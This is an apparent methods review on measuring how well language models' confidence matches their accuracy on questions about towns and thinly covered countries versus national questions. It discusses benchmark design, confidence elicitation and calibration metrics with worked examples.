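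Part of the calibration gap between languages may come from differences in question difficulty. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), models' expected calibration error (ECE) in African languages was 0.19 higher than in English overall, but 0.09 lower than on the hardest English questions, where the models gave many confident wrong answers. Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that language still predicted calibration error after adjusting for accuracy. Neither result shows the effect of place. The closest evidence on that is Kale's finding that, in Marathi, calibration error rose far more on local questions than on translated ones.

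A model that assumes a default country can be miscalibrated even when it knows every answer. Suppose a tester asks for the emergency number in English seven times, once on behalf of a user in each of LocQA's seven English-speaking countries, without naming the country. The model answers 911 each time with 95% confidence. That is right in the United States and Canada but wrong in the United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa, so accuracy is 29% and the ECE is 0.66. If the tester names the country and the model gets all seven right at 95% confidence, the ECE is 0.05. If the tester leaves the country out but marks 911 as the only right answer, the ECE is also 0.05, even though users in five countries still get the wrong number.

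When the place is unknown, a calibrated confidence has to allow for where the user might be:

confidence = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of people asking who live in the first location, and r₁ is the chance that the answer is right there. If 60% of the people asking live in the United States or Canada, a model that assigns 100% probability to 911 being the emergency number in those two countries should give 911 only 60% confidence as its answer. Asking which country the user is in would be better than giving any number.

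Such errors may also be hard to detect from the model's internal states. A model that gives an American answer to an Australian question has plausibly learned a misleading association, because it has seen that answer many times and the answer is correct for the United States. Cheang and colleagues' detectors could barely detect errors of this kind.

A tester who wants to measure local knowledge should name the place in every question, in both languages, and test questions that name no place separately. The separate test needs a rule for grading answers that say which place they apply to. In *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark of information-seeking questions, a response that assumes American rules without any cue from the user fails unless it says prominently that the information is specific to the United States or tells the user to check local rules. For local questions, naming the country may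 not be enough. One of LocQA's questions is whether drivers may turn right at a red light. The usual answer for the United States is yes, but in New York City it is no unless a sign allows it.

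## Matching local and national questions and measuring accuracy

Suppose a model gets 80% of a set of national questions right and 50% of a set of local ones. The model may know less about towns, but the local questions may also have required exact figures while the national ones required famous names, or half of the local events may have happened after the model's training data ended. A tester can attribute the gap to place only if the two sets are otherwise alike. Testers have to match the sets before measuring calibration, because a mismatch that lowers accuracy on local questions can also make the model look overconfident about them.

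### What to hold equal

The table lists the properties most likely to distort the comparison.

| Property | What goes wrong if it differs | How to make it equal |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Guessing pays off far more often on multiple-choice questions than on free-text ones | Use one template, with the same number of options |
| Answer type | Models recall names more often than dates or figures | Ask for a name in both sets, or for a number in both |
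| Precision | One set may accept any answer within 10% while the other demands the exact figure | Set one tolerance for both, and also report scores at a second one |
| Date | A closed-book model cannot know what happened after its training data ended | Pair events from the same month, well before that point |
| Difficulty | One set may need more reasoning or offer more tempting wrong answers | Have people rate or answer both sets with the source in front of them |

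Testers can keep the form and answer type of questions the same by using a shared template. Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025), in *Around the World in 24 Hours*, asked what time it was in each of 289 cities, changing only the names, dates and times. Paired facts match questions more closely, because the tester asks for the same fact about each place. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, used 100 such questions on official statistics, such as the total fertility rate, for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States.

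Difficulty is the hardest property to match. People who rate questions from memory will rate those about small towns as harder because the towns are unfamiliar. If the tester then drops local questions until the ratings match, only questions about famous towns will remain, which removes the effect under study. Raters should read the source passage first so that they judge the question's wording and reasoning, not its obscurity. Kandpal and colleagues ran a similar check and found that people with the source text did best on questions about rare facts.

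Letting people search the web is a weaker check, because a small town's page may be hard to find, but it shows whether a careful person can answer the questions at all. In *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time answered 150 questions about government services and got 92.67% right on average. Calculating such a score separately for local and national questions would show whether people also find the local ones harder.

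### A matched pair

*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025) tested whether models could judge claims from national and local news stories. Its example of a national claim is that the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics would take place on July 26, and its local example is that a free rave hosted by Watertown, Massachusetts, on July 15, 2024, would take place at Arsenal Park.

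The claims differ in more than place, since one concerns a date and the other a venue. The organisers of the Olympics also announced their date well in advance, so GPT-4o, one of the models in the study, could learn it from its training data. That data ended in October 2023, long before a rave the following July would have made the news, so the model could not have known the answer however much local news coverage Watertown had.

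A better pair starts from one template, such as "Who presided over this elected body in June 2020?"

- Who was Speaker of the US House of Representatives in June 2020? (Nancy Pelosi)
- Who was president of the Town Council of Watertown, Massachusetts, in June 2020? (Mark Sideris)

Both questions ask for one person's name, concern an elected body, and refer to a month well before the end of any recent model's training data. The grader can apply the same rule to both, such as accepting a surname alone if the rest of the answer doesn't contradict it.

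The pair is still not perfectly matched, because the national question is harder in one respect. Sideris had held his post since 2010, so any article about the council from that decade would give the right name. Pelosi lost hers in 2011 and regained it in 2019, so a model that confuses dates might answer Paul Ryan. This difference would hide some of the gap. The tester can offset it by adding pairs in which the local office changed hands recently.

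No single pair shows much, but a few hundred do. The useful ones are those where the model gets only one of the two questions right:

accuracy gap = (pairs with only the national answer right − pairs with only the local answer right) / all pairs

Suppose a model answers 200 matched pairs of local and national questions. It gets both answers right in 70 pairs, only the national one in 80, only the local one in 10 and neither in 40. Its accuracy is 75% on national questions and 40% on local ones, and the gap is (80 − 10) / 200, or 35 points. The margin of error is about 8 points.

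### Claims from invented news stories

Yao and her coauthors had two models, GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM, write roughly 90 news stories. They used the same general template for every prompt and changed only the scenario. Each scenario contained a mistake about the event, its time, its location or the people involved. In one prompt, they asked for a report on Aryna Sabalenka winning the Australian Open on January 20, 2024, although the final took place on January 27.

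The researchers then extracted 1,337 checkable claims by hand, rewrote each to make sense on its own, and checked them with web searches. They gave the models one claim at a time, told them the date was August 1, 2024, and asked whether the claim was accurate or false. The table shows what they call the error rate.

| Author of the stories | Model judging the claims | National claims | Local claims |
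|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 38.9% of 496 | 79.6% of 201 |
| GPT-4o | GLM-4 | 50.8% of 496 | 86.1% of 201 |
| GLM | GPT-4o | 31.0% of 462 | 74.7% of 178 |
| GLM | GLM-4 | 42.0% of 462 | 73.6% of 178 |

The gap is between 32 and 44 points in every row. But an error here can be a wrong verdict, a right verdict with a wrong reason, or an abstention. When GPT-4o judged claims from its own stories, it made 353 errors, of which 315 (89%) were abstentions, 33 were wrong verdicts, and 5 were right verdicts with wrong reasons.

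Yao and colleagues don't split these three outcomes by place, but their totals give a range for the abstention rates. Only 38 errors in total were not abstentions, so at least 122 of the 160 errors on local claims must have been abstentions. GPT-4o was therefore clearly more reluctant to judge local claims, abstaining on 61% to 80% of them, compared with 31% to 39% of national ones.

Assessing calibration requires knowing how often the model was right when it gave a verdict, but the totals here are consistent with almost any rate. The table shows the two extremes.

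| | If all 38 other errors were on local claims | If all 38 were on national claims |
|---|---|---|
| Local claims judged | 79 | 41 |
| Share of those verdicts that were right | 58% | 100% |
| National claims judged | 303 | 341 |
| Share of those verdicts that were right | 100% | 90% |

In the first case, GPT-4o often judged local claims wrongly, and a user would have had good reason to distrust its verdicts. In the second, it abstained whenever it didn't know about a local event and was right whenever it gave a verdict. The published error rates are the same in both cases.

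The mix of true and false claims may also explain part of the gap. GPT-4o made errors on 62% of the false claims and only 13% of the true ones, again mostly by abstaining. If local stories contained more false claims, they would have had a higher error rate even if place didn't matter. But this cannot explain the whole gap. Even if all 201 local claims had been false, the error rates would have been about 62% for local claims and 46% for national ones, a gap of 16 points compared with the 41 that the researchers found.

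Dates probably account for some of the rest. In one of the paper's examples, the model abstained on a claim about the Watertown rave, explaining that it had no real-time information and recommending local event listings. That was sensible, since the rave may never have happened. The paper also found that search results reduced abstentions but increased wrong verdicts.

### Questions about US counties

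Gao and colleagues built LocalBench from much more material. It has 14,782 questions about 526 counties in 49 US states, drawn from three kinds of source:

- 6,120 questions come from the census and other official data. They cover 34 indicators, such as average travel time to work and the number of public libraries, for each of 180 counties, with 60 counties from each of the urban, suburban and rural groups.
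- 4,000 come from local forums on Reddit, with posts from January 2024 to March 2025.
- 4,662 come from a collection of local news articles published between April 2020 and December 2021.

OpenAI's o3 model wrote the forum and news questions from the source texts. A second model, trained on 473 human-labelled examples, then checked each question against nine criteria, such as whether it had a single factual answer and whether it was really about the county. Questions that failed went back to o3 with feedback up to three times, and the researchers dropped those that still failed. One criterion excluded trivial and impossibly hard questions, but this doesn't make urban and rural questions equally difficult.

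The researchers counted a numerical answer as right if it was within 2% of the true figure. For other questions, the main score came from GPT-4o-mini, which compared each answer with the reference and agreed with human graders on 96% of a sample of 200. The results have 13 entries because the researchers tested 11 models and also ran two of them with web search. The table gives the closed-book results.

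| Model | Right, non-numerical questions | Right, numerical questions | Numerical questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 12.8% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 43.7% | 8.4% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 7.1% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 6.2% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.0% | 2.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.7% | 4.9% | 99.1% |
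| Qwen3 14B | 27.5% | 4.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 235B | 27.3% | 6.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.9% | 3.1% | 75.2% |

Accuracy scores also depend on how refusals are counted. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have the same accuracy on numerical questions, but GPT-4o answered only 39.8% of them. If that accuracy counts refusals as wrong answers, about 16% of the figures GPT-4o gave were right, more than twice GPT-4.1's share. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the non-numerical questions and GPT-4.1 did worse.

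These scores are low, but they don't show that models know less about local matters than national ones, because LocalBench has no national questions for comparison. The 2% tolerance may lower the numerical scores as much as the local subject matter does. If the average commute in a county takes 25 minutes, an answer of 25.4 counts as right and 25.6 as wrong. Few people could give even the average US commute that precisely.

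Running the same pipeline on national newspapers from the same months would be an easy way to add a national set of news questions. The official data are harder to match, since there is only one national value for each of the 34 indicators. Asking about states would give up to 1,700 regional questions in the same form.

The paper's conclusion says that LocalBench uncovers persistent failures in "confidence calibration", but the evidence for this is thin. The confidence described in the main text is the probability that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave its own verdict. An appendix defines a second measure, the confidence each tested model reported in its own answer, and another gives the correlation between that confidence and the judge's verdicts on the non-numerical questions. The correlation was 0.434 for GPT-4o, 0.347 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.294 for GPT-4.1 and −0.090 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini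 2.5 Pro was the most accurate closed-book model, but its confidence was the least informative about whether its answers were right.

That finding is useful, but it concerns discrimination, which can be good even when calibration is poor. To measure calibration, the researchers would also need to compare average confidence with accuracy. To show that local questions widen the gap between the two, they would need to test national questions as well.

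### The same kind of question at three levels of government

The models in LocalBench date from 2025 or earlier. CIVI tests newer models and comes closest to having matched local and national question sets. It has 4,097 multiple-choice questions about government services in the United States, Canada and Australia, such as who can claim a benefit or how to apply for a police check. The questions are based on 16 official web pages for each combination of country, subject (public order, economic affairs, health or social protection) and level of government (federal, state or local). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions, and two experts checked each one.

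Every question has eight options, and a model must select all the correct ones and no others. There are 255 ways to select at least one of eight options, so a random guess is rarely right. On average, the ten models got 65.6% of federal questions right, 62.6% of state ones and 56.7% of local ones. The gap between federal and local accuracy varied widely by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 22.5 points worse on local questions, while GPT-5.4 did 1.9 points better, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

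The models could search the web for these scores, and those that didn't search on nearly every question searched far more often on local ones. Their memory of local services may therefore be worse than the scores suggest. Liu and colleagues also ran the models without search, which lowered accuracy by 10 points on average, but they report those results only for all levels combined.

The design equalises form, answer type and the number of source pages, but not the number of questions per page. Public order questions make up 19% of the federal set and 27% of the local set, while health questions make up 26% and 18%. If public order questions are harder for models, part of the gap comes from subject matter. Giving the 36 combinations equal weight when averaging their scores would fix this.

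CIVI's local questions also come from places with good websites. One expert took pages on snow clearing from the website of Toronto, Canada's largest city. Nobody knows how much larger the gap would be for a town whose rules appear only in a scanned document.

### The same question about three countries

NaijaFacts matches its questions more closely still, though it compares countries with each other, not towns with countries. Nigerian speakers and statistics experts wrote 100 questions about national population and health statistics, then asked eight models the same questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. The versions therefore differ in how thinly the country is covered. In English, the models averaged about 50% for the United States, 49% for the United Kingdom and 20% for Nigeria. Asking in Yorùbá, the Nigerian language in which the models did worst, lowered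 the Nigerian score by only another 9 points.

The gap was wider than average for the newest and strongest models in the study. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 each got 28% of the Nigerian questions right in English, and Grok 4.6 got 29%. The same three models scored between 66% and 79% on the British and American versions, a gap of at least 37 points, compared with an average of 30.

Three features of the design may affect the size of the gap. An AI research assistant found the British and American answers, which the question writers then checked. The figures such a tool finds easily may be the ones models are most likely to have seen. A single survey report supplied 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers, so the Nigerian score depends heavily on how well the models learned that one document. Claude Opus 5 graded all the answers, including its own. It accepted rounded figures and rejected materially different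 ones, but it had no fixed tolerance.

Afolabi and colleagues argue that a country's prominence online cannot explain the result, because the United States is far more prominent than the United Kingdom and the models scored about the same on both. This is evidence against the idea that more text about a country always means more right answers. But British official statistics also get plenty of coverage, so coverage of the statistics themselves could still be the cause.

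The gap also depends on the kind of fact. The researchers wrote about 120 English questions for each of the 54 African countries and gave them to the best model. It correctly answered 26% of the questions on statistics, 96% of those on culture and 98% of those on politics. Wealthier countries could therefore score at most four points higher on the culture and politics questions. A test of well-known political facts would show almost no difference between places, while a test of survey figures would show a very large one.

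### News events in 22 countries

Most local questions are probably about events rather than official statistics. For *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) tested how well models recall events in 22 countries. They collected the news articles cited on Wikipedia's year-by-year pages of notable events in each country and had DeepSeek-V3 write questions from them. This gave 17,370 questions in English, along with translations for countries where people mainly speak another language. Nine models answered them without search, and DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers, agreeing with a human on 88.5% of a sample of 200.

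For 12 of the 22 countries, accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, and accuracy for the Democratic Republic of the Congo was among the lowest. Accuracy rose with the size of a country's economy, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation between accuracy and population was only 0.15.

Differences in when the events happened distort the full comparison. About 78% of the Congolese questions concern events from 2023 or later, compared with 31% of the American ones, and several models' training data ended in 2023. Almeida and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with events from before 2023. The gap was still at least 20 points for nine countries and reached 40. But this left only 31 English questions about the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so one model's score for that country could easily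 be off by 15 points or more. The averages over nine models are steadier, but they depend on the same 31 questions.

The number of events also varies by country, with 4,242 questions about the United Kingdom and 59 in English about Papua New Guinea. A short list of a year's events probably contains only the biggest ones, while a long list also includes minor ones. If so, the test compares Papua New Guinea's most famous events with a mixture of famous and obscure British ones, and comparing equally important events would show a larger gap.

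TiEBe counts refusals as wrong, as did the study of invented news stories. Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, refused unusually often, even on events well within its training period, so its low score is partly due to refusals rather than incorrect answers.

### When thinly covered places come out ahead

Two studies found the opposite or nearly opposite pattern. Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, asked four open-weight models for statistics about AI in countries around the world, such as the number of AI publications or patents in a given year. The questions covered 18 indicators and about 2,990 combinations of country, indicator and year, each in three wordings, for a total of 35,880 responses. A numerical answer counted as accurate if it was within 10% of the recorded value and as a fabrication otherwise.

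Of the responses, 27.4% were accurate. The share was highest for Africa, at 35.1%, followed by the Americas (30.2%), Asia (28.1%), Europe (24.4%) and Oceania (23.5%). Models fabricated answers for 77% to 79% of questions about richer countries (the Global North) and 65% to 69% of those about poorer ones (the Global South), depending on where the models' developers were based.

One of Hung's two explanations is that a 10% tolerance favors countries with small numbers. In his example, a model that gives 40 publications for a country with 44 is accurate, while one that gives 12,000 for a country with 15,000 is not. This example doesn't really support the point, because the first answer is 9% off and the second is 20% off. The tolerance is proportionally the same for both countries, and it is stricter for very small counts. If the true value is 4, the only whole number within 10% is 4 itself.

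Small numbers are easier to guess, though. One indicator is the number of AI-related laws each of 124 countries passed in 2023, and most passed none. If the true figure was zero for 100 of these countries, a model that always answered zero would be right 81% of the time. It would do best on the countries with the least AI legislation, which tend to be poorer. The problem comes from the type of answer as much as from its precision, and testers can detect it by comparing each model with the best constant guess.

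Hung's other explanation is more convincing. Some indicators have recorded values only for certain countries, and the hardest indicators mostly cover rich countries. Only about two dozen countries have values for the computing power used to train AI models and the size of those models, and 1.8% of the responses were accurate. These questions lower the scores of rich countries and have little effect on those of other countries. The statistical analysis adjusts for broad themes such as safety or regulation but not for individual indicators, which cover different countries even within a theme. A fair comparison would use only indicators and years with values for both regions.

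NaijaFacts meets that condition, since every question has an answer for all three countries, and there the gap is in the usual direction. The choice of questions therefore probably produced much of the reversal in Hung's audit. His study also provides little evidence about calibration. He calls the wrong figures "confident fabrication", but he didn't ask the models how sure they were, and they declined to answer less than 0.1% of the time.

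In the other study, on time and place, Holtermann and colleagues told eight open models the date and time in one city and asked for the time in another. The best model, Llama 3 70B, got 56.1% of these questions right, and 33.4% when it also had to add some hours. It did best on questions about African countries and well on South America and the area around Russia, but worse on North America and Oceania. The researchers found no clear pattern by region, income or population, though they had expected the models to do better on Western countries.

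Daylight saving time is probably part of the reason. Most African and South American countries, and Russia, keep the same time all year, while most of the United States, Canada and New Zealand change their clocks. In a sample of 200 wrong answers from Llama 3 70B, about a quarter came from mistakes with daylight saving time. A question about Nairobi is therefore easier than one about Chicago, even though both use the same template.

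The test also measures reasoning more than knowledge of places. Llama 3 70B gave the correct time zone for 90% of the cities when asked directly, and its accuracy on the harder questions rose to 76.3% when they included the time zones. A model can know the local fact and still get the answer wrong, so its score on this test is weak evidence of how much it has read about Africa.

The same study did find an effect of familiarity. It measured how improbable the sentence "I live in" followed by the name of the city and country was under each model. Names that appear often in a model's training data should make the sentence more probable. Llama 3 70B got 53.9% of questions right when both cities were in the second most familiar quarter, but only 29.9% when both were in the least familiar one. The measure is crude, because an unusual spelling can also make a name improbable. But grouping cities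 only by continent would hide this drop, since every continent has both familiar and unfamiliar cities.

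## Measuring confidence and comparing calibration

With two matched question sets and a grading rule, a tester can measure a model's accuracy on questions about towns and on national questions. Measuring calibration also requires the model's confidence in each answer. There are at least five ways to get this confidence, and they can give very different numbers for the same answer.

### Ways to obtain confidence

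| Source of confidence | How to get it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated before answering | Show the model the question and ask how likely it is to get it right | Anything that comes up only while answering |
| Stated after answering | Show the model the question and its answer, and ask how likely the answer is to be right | Many models give a high number whatever the answer |
| Output probabilities | Read the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer | It measures how likely the wording is, and developers of commercial models often don't release it |
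| Agreement across samples | Ask the same question ten times and take the share of matching answers | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| Abstention | Let the model decline to answer | How sure the model was of the answers it did give |

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that a model's confidence before answering and its confidence after answering estimate different things. If a model would name the right council president of Watertown in six attempts out of ten, its confidence before answering should be 60%. After answering, its confidence should be higher if it gave the correct name, Mark Sideris, and lower if it named someone else. Finlay and colleagues trained a model to give both numbers and scored each against its own target. On maths problems, this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by 52.5% compared with the best version trained to give one number.

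Models also seem to assess an answer while producing it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found signs of this assessment inside models, next to the answer, before they stated a confidence score. These signs explained differences in stated confidence that output probabilities did not. A confidence score stated after the answer can therefore draw on more information than one stated before it.

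Many models make little use of that information. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. For such models, the ECE rises by as much as accuracy falls, so a calibration test adds no information beyond accuracy.

Output probabilities depend heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only that text, using five open models and four sets of questions. The average probability of the same answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed which of output probabilities and stated confidence had the lower ECE. A tester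 should therefore use identical prompt wording for local and national questions. Adding a line such as "The user lives in Watertown" to the local ones could change the probabilities by itself.

Agreement across samples is probably a good measure of confidence for some local questions and a poor one for others. If a model has no information about a village, its answers about the mayor's name should vary, and the low agreement will correctly indicate that they are unreliable. But if it confuses a suburb with the neighbouring city, it may name the city's mayor in every sample. As *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes, consistent answers are not necessarily correct.

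*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* compared most of these methods on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Output probabilities were best calibrated, followed by agreement across samples, then phrases such as "probably", and finally stated numbers. The questions excluded anything that required cultural or regional knowledge, so the order could differ for local ones. The study also found that Italian and Hindi speakers read the least certain phrases as expressing more confidence than speakers of the other languages did, while Japanese speakers read the most certain phrases as expressing less. A tester who converts phrases into probabilities therefore needs a separate conversion for each language.

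Abstention shows only whether a model's confidence fell below some unknown threshold, and that threshold varies widely between models. In the MSQA test of cultural knowledge, Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 declined 38.8% of questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro only 1.6%. Claude answered a smaller share of all questions correctly (39.5% against 50.4%) but a larger share of those it attempted (64.5% against 51.2%).

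If a model declines more local questions than national ones, as GPT-4o did with the claims in Yao and colleagues' test, the remaining local answers are the ones it was most willing to give. Comparing them with nearly all the national answers would be unfair. A better test requires an answer and a probability, however low, for every question and measures abstention separately.

### A worked example

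Suppose a model answers 200 national questions and 200 matched local ones, and states its confidence after each answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, it states only 90% or 60%.

| Set | Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | 90% | 120 | 105 | 87.5% |
| National | 60% | 80 | 50 | 62.5% |
| Local | 90% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Local | 60% | 100 | 30 | 30% |

On national questions, accuracy in both groups is within 2.5 points of the stated confidence, so the ECE is 0.025. On local questions, stated confidence is 30 points too high in both groups, so the ECE is 0.30. Average confidence falls only from 78% to 75%, while accuracy falls from 77.5% to 45%.

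The Brier score also gets worse. The squared error is 0.01 for a right answer at 90%, 0.81 for a wrong answer at 90%, 0.16 for a right answer at 60% and 0.36 for a wrong answer at 60%:

- National: (105 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 50 × 0.16 + 30 × 0.36) / 200 = 0.16
- Local: (60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81 + 30 × 0.16 + 70 × 0.36) / 200 = 0.315

Discrimination is nearly the same on both sets, with an AUROC of 0.67 on the national set and 0.65 on the local set. The national set has 155 right answers and 45 wrong ones, which make 6,975 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 3,150 of these pairs and the same confidence in 3,075, and AUROC counts each tie as half. The local set has 9,900 pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 4,200 and the same confidence in 4,500.

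When this model says it is 90% confident in an answer about a town, a user can't assume the answer has a 90% chance of being correct, but can still trust it more than an answer with 60% confidence.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score combines the level of confidence, the ranking of answers and the difficulty of the questions. When every answer in a group has the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

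Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = (n₁/N) × (a₁ − c₁)² + (n₂/N) × (a₂ − c₂)² + …
- resolution = (n₁/N) × (a₁ − a)² + (n₂/N) × (a₂ − a)² + …
- uncertainty = a × (1 − a)

Here a is the accuracy on the whole set, and the other symbols mean the same as in the ECE formula. Reliability measures how far confidence is from accuracy, so despite its name, lower is better. Resolution measures how well the groups separate answers likely to be right from those that are not, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right.

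| | National | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.001 | 0.090 |
| Resolution | 0.015 | 0.023 |
| Uncertainty | 0.174 | 0.248 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.315 |

The local score is 0.155 worse. A little over half of that, 0.089, comes from the reliability term, which measures miscalibration. Another 0.073 comes from the uncertainty term, which is higher because the model knows less about the towns. Resolution is slightly better on the local set and reduces the gap by 0.008.

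If the model's confidence were 30 points lower on every local answer, the reliability term would be zero and the local Brier score would be 0.225. That is still worse than the national score, but no further change to the two confidence levels could improve it.

The ECE alone can also make a model look better than it is. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero but gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. If the model in the example gave 77.5% to every national answer and 45% to every local one, its ECE would be zero on both sets, and its AUROC within each set would be 0.5, no better than chance. Pooling the two sets would raise the AUROC to 0.67, because national answers are right more often and have higher confidence. The tester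 should therefore calculate the AUROC separately for each set.

### Adjusting for a difference in accuracy

Some researchers think that comparing the ECE of two sets of answers is unfair when their accuracy differs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider two models that give every answer the same confidence, q. A model with accuracy a then has an ECE of |a − q|, so if both models are overconfident, the more accurate one has the lower ECE. When the researchers compared small and large models, adjusting for accuracy changed which model looked better calibrated in up to 53% of cases, depending on the method.

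One of their adjustments gives each answer from the more accurate set a weight, so that the weighted accuracy matches the other set. Applied to places, with aₙ as national accuracy and aₗ as local accuracy, the weights for national answers are:

- right answers: aₗ / aₙ
- wrong answers: (1 − aₗ) / (1 − aₙ)

In the worked example, each right national answer gets a weight of 0.45 / 0.775 = 0.58, and each wrong one gets a weight of 0.55 / 0.225 = 2.44. The national ECE rises from 0.025 to 0.30, the same as the local figure, because the model's average confidence on both sets is about 80% when it is right and about 70% when it is wrong.

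Users will still find that local answers stated at 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time, so the model is not equally well calibrated on local and national questions in the sense that matters to them. The adjustment can even make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated. A model that states 90% confidence on national questions and 30% on local ones, and is right exactly that often, would have a national ECE of 0.60 after the adjustment.

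Yang and colleagues designed their method to compare models on the same questions, and it works better for that than for comparing places. When comparing places, the unadjusted ECE shows whether users can rely on the model's stated confidence as given, while the adjusted ECE shows whether the model is worse in some places at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Testers can report both, but should not use the adjusted figure to dismiss a gap in the unadjusted one.

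### The Marathi study

Kale measured calibration on local questions, general questions and translations of the general questions. Marathi is the main language of Maharashtra, a state in western India. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each first estimated the chance that they would answer a question correctly, without trying to solve it. Each model then answered the question in a separate prompt. Finally, it saw the question with its own answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

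The English questions were 750 trivia questions from the public TriviaQA collection, 500 maths problems and 400 logic puzzles. Kale translated all of them into Marathi with Google Translate, and two native speakers checked samples. For the local set, three native speakers wrote 201 questions from stories in Marathi news outlets, all published before the models' training data ended. One asks where in the city of Nashik an environmental court halted tree felling in 2022, and the answer is Tapovan.

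The table compares the trivia questions, which are the closest in kind to the local ones, with their translations and with the local set.

| Model and time of confidence | ECE, English | ECE, translated | ECE, local | AUROC, English | AUROC, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before answering | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.567 | 0.521 |
| GPT-5.4, after answering | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 | 0.606 | 0.579 |
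| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 | 0.656 | 0.558 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 | 0.703 | 0.616 |

Translation made little difference to GPT-5.4's ECE and raised Claude's by about 0.05. Moving from translated questions to local ones raised the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the model and on when it stated its confidence. If language were the main cause of poor calibration in Marathi, translation should have caused most of the increase.

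The timing of the confidence estimate also mattered more for local questions. On English trivia, each model was about as well calibrated before answering as after, and Kale suggests that estimating confidence before answering, which takes less compute, may be enough for factual recall. On local questions, both models' ECE was about a third lower after answering. One possible reason is that a question about Nashik looks easy until the model has to name a particular area.

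### Whether place explains the Marathi result

Kale concedes that the local and translated sets differ in several ways besides place, and that the gap "cannot be attributed to locality alone". Several of these differences could raise the local ECE.

Difficulty is the most obvious alternative explanation for poor calibration on local questions. On the English logic puzzles, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.483 before answering, which is higher than its 0.421 on local Marathi questions. Hard questions can therefore produce errors this large even when they don't involve a thinly covered place. Kale doesn't report how many local questions the models got right, which makes it harder to check whether difficulty explains the result. An ECE of 0.421 could come from 90% confidence and 48% accuracy, or from 60% confidence and 18% accuracy. In the first case the model would have stayed confident despite its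 lack of knowledge, while in the second its confidence would have dropped a lot, but not enough to match its accuracy.

Some of the local questions may also have more than one right answer. One asks which city Bachchu Kadu, a party leader, was touring in 2023, and the reference answer is Solapur. Party leaders visit many cities in a year, so a model that correctly named another one would probably be marked wrong, and its confidence would count as overconfidence. TriviaQA, by contrast, has been public since 2017, so the models may have seen some of its questions and answers in training.

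The translated and local questions were also graded differently. A translated question's answer counted as right if it matched the reference answer in either English or Marathi. Native speakers graded the local answers by hand from 0 to 1, with partial credit. If a model answered with 90% confidence and a grader gave the answer 0.5, right-or-wrong grading would have given it 0 or 1 instead, so partial credit could raise or lower the ECE.

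Many of the questions may not be local. The outlets include Zee News Marathi, Maharashtra Times and ABP Majha, which cover a state of more than 100 million people. Many of their stories are regional by the definitions used for other tests, and some may also have appeared in India's national press. Including questions from these stories would tend to make the measured gap smaller than the gap for truly local questions.

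The local set also has only 201 questions, and Kale gives intervals for the English results but not for the local ones. The local ECE could plausibly be off by about 0.07 in either direction. The increases in ECE before answering are all more than 0.2, which is too large to be chance. The smallest increase, GPT-5.4's 0.098 after answering, could really be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.17. The evidence on ranking is much weaker, because the local AUROC could be off by about 0.08 and three of the four drops from English are no larger than 0.09. GPT-5.4 also ranked its English trivia answers only a little better than chance, so it had little ranking ability to lose.

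A set of national questions from the same source would settle most of these doubts. The same three people could write 201 questions about India's parliament or its national cricket team, using the same outlets and months, and the same graders could mark the answers. If the models' ECE on those questions were also around 0.4, the high error would come from Marathi news questions in general. If it were near the 0.12 to 0.21 of the translated trivia, the regional subject matter would be a much better explanation.

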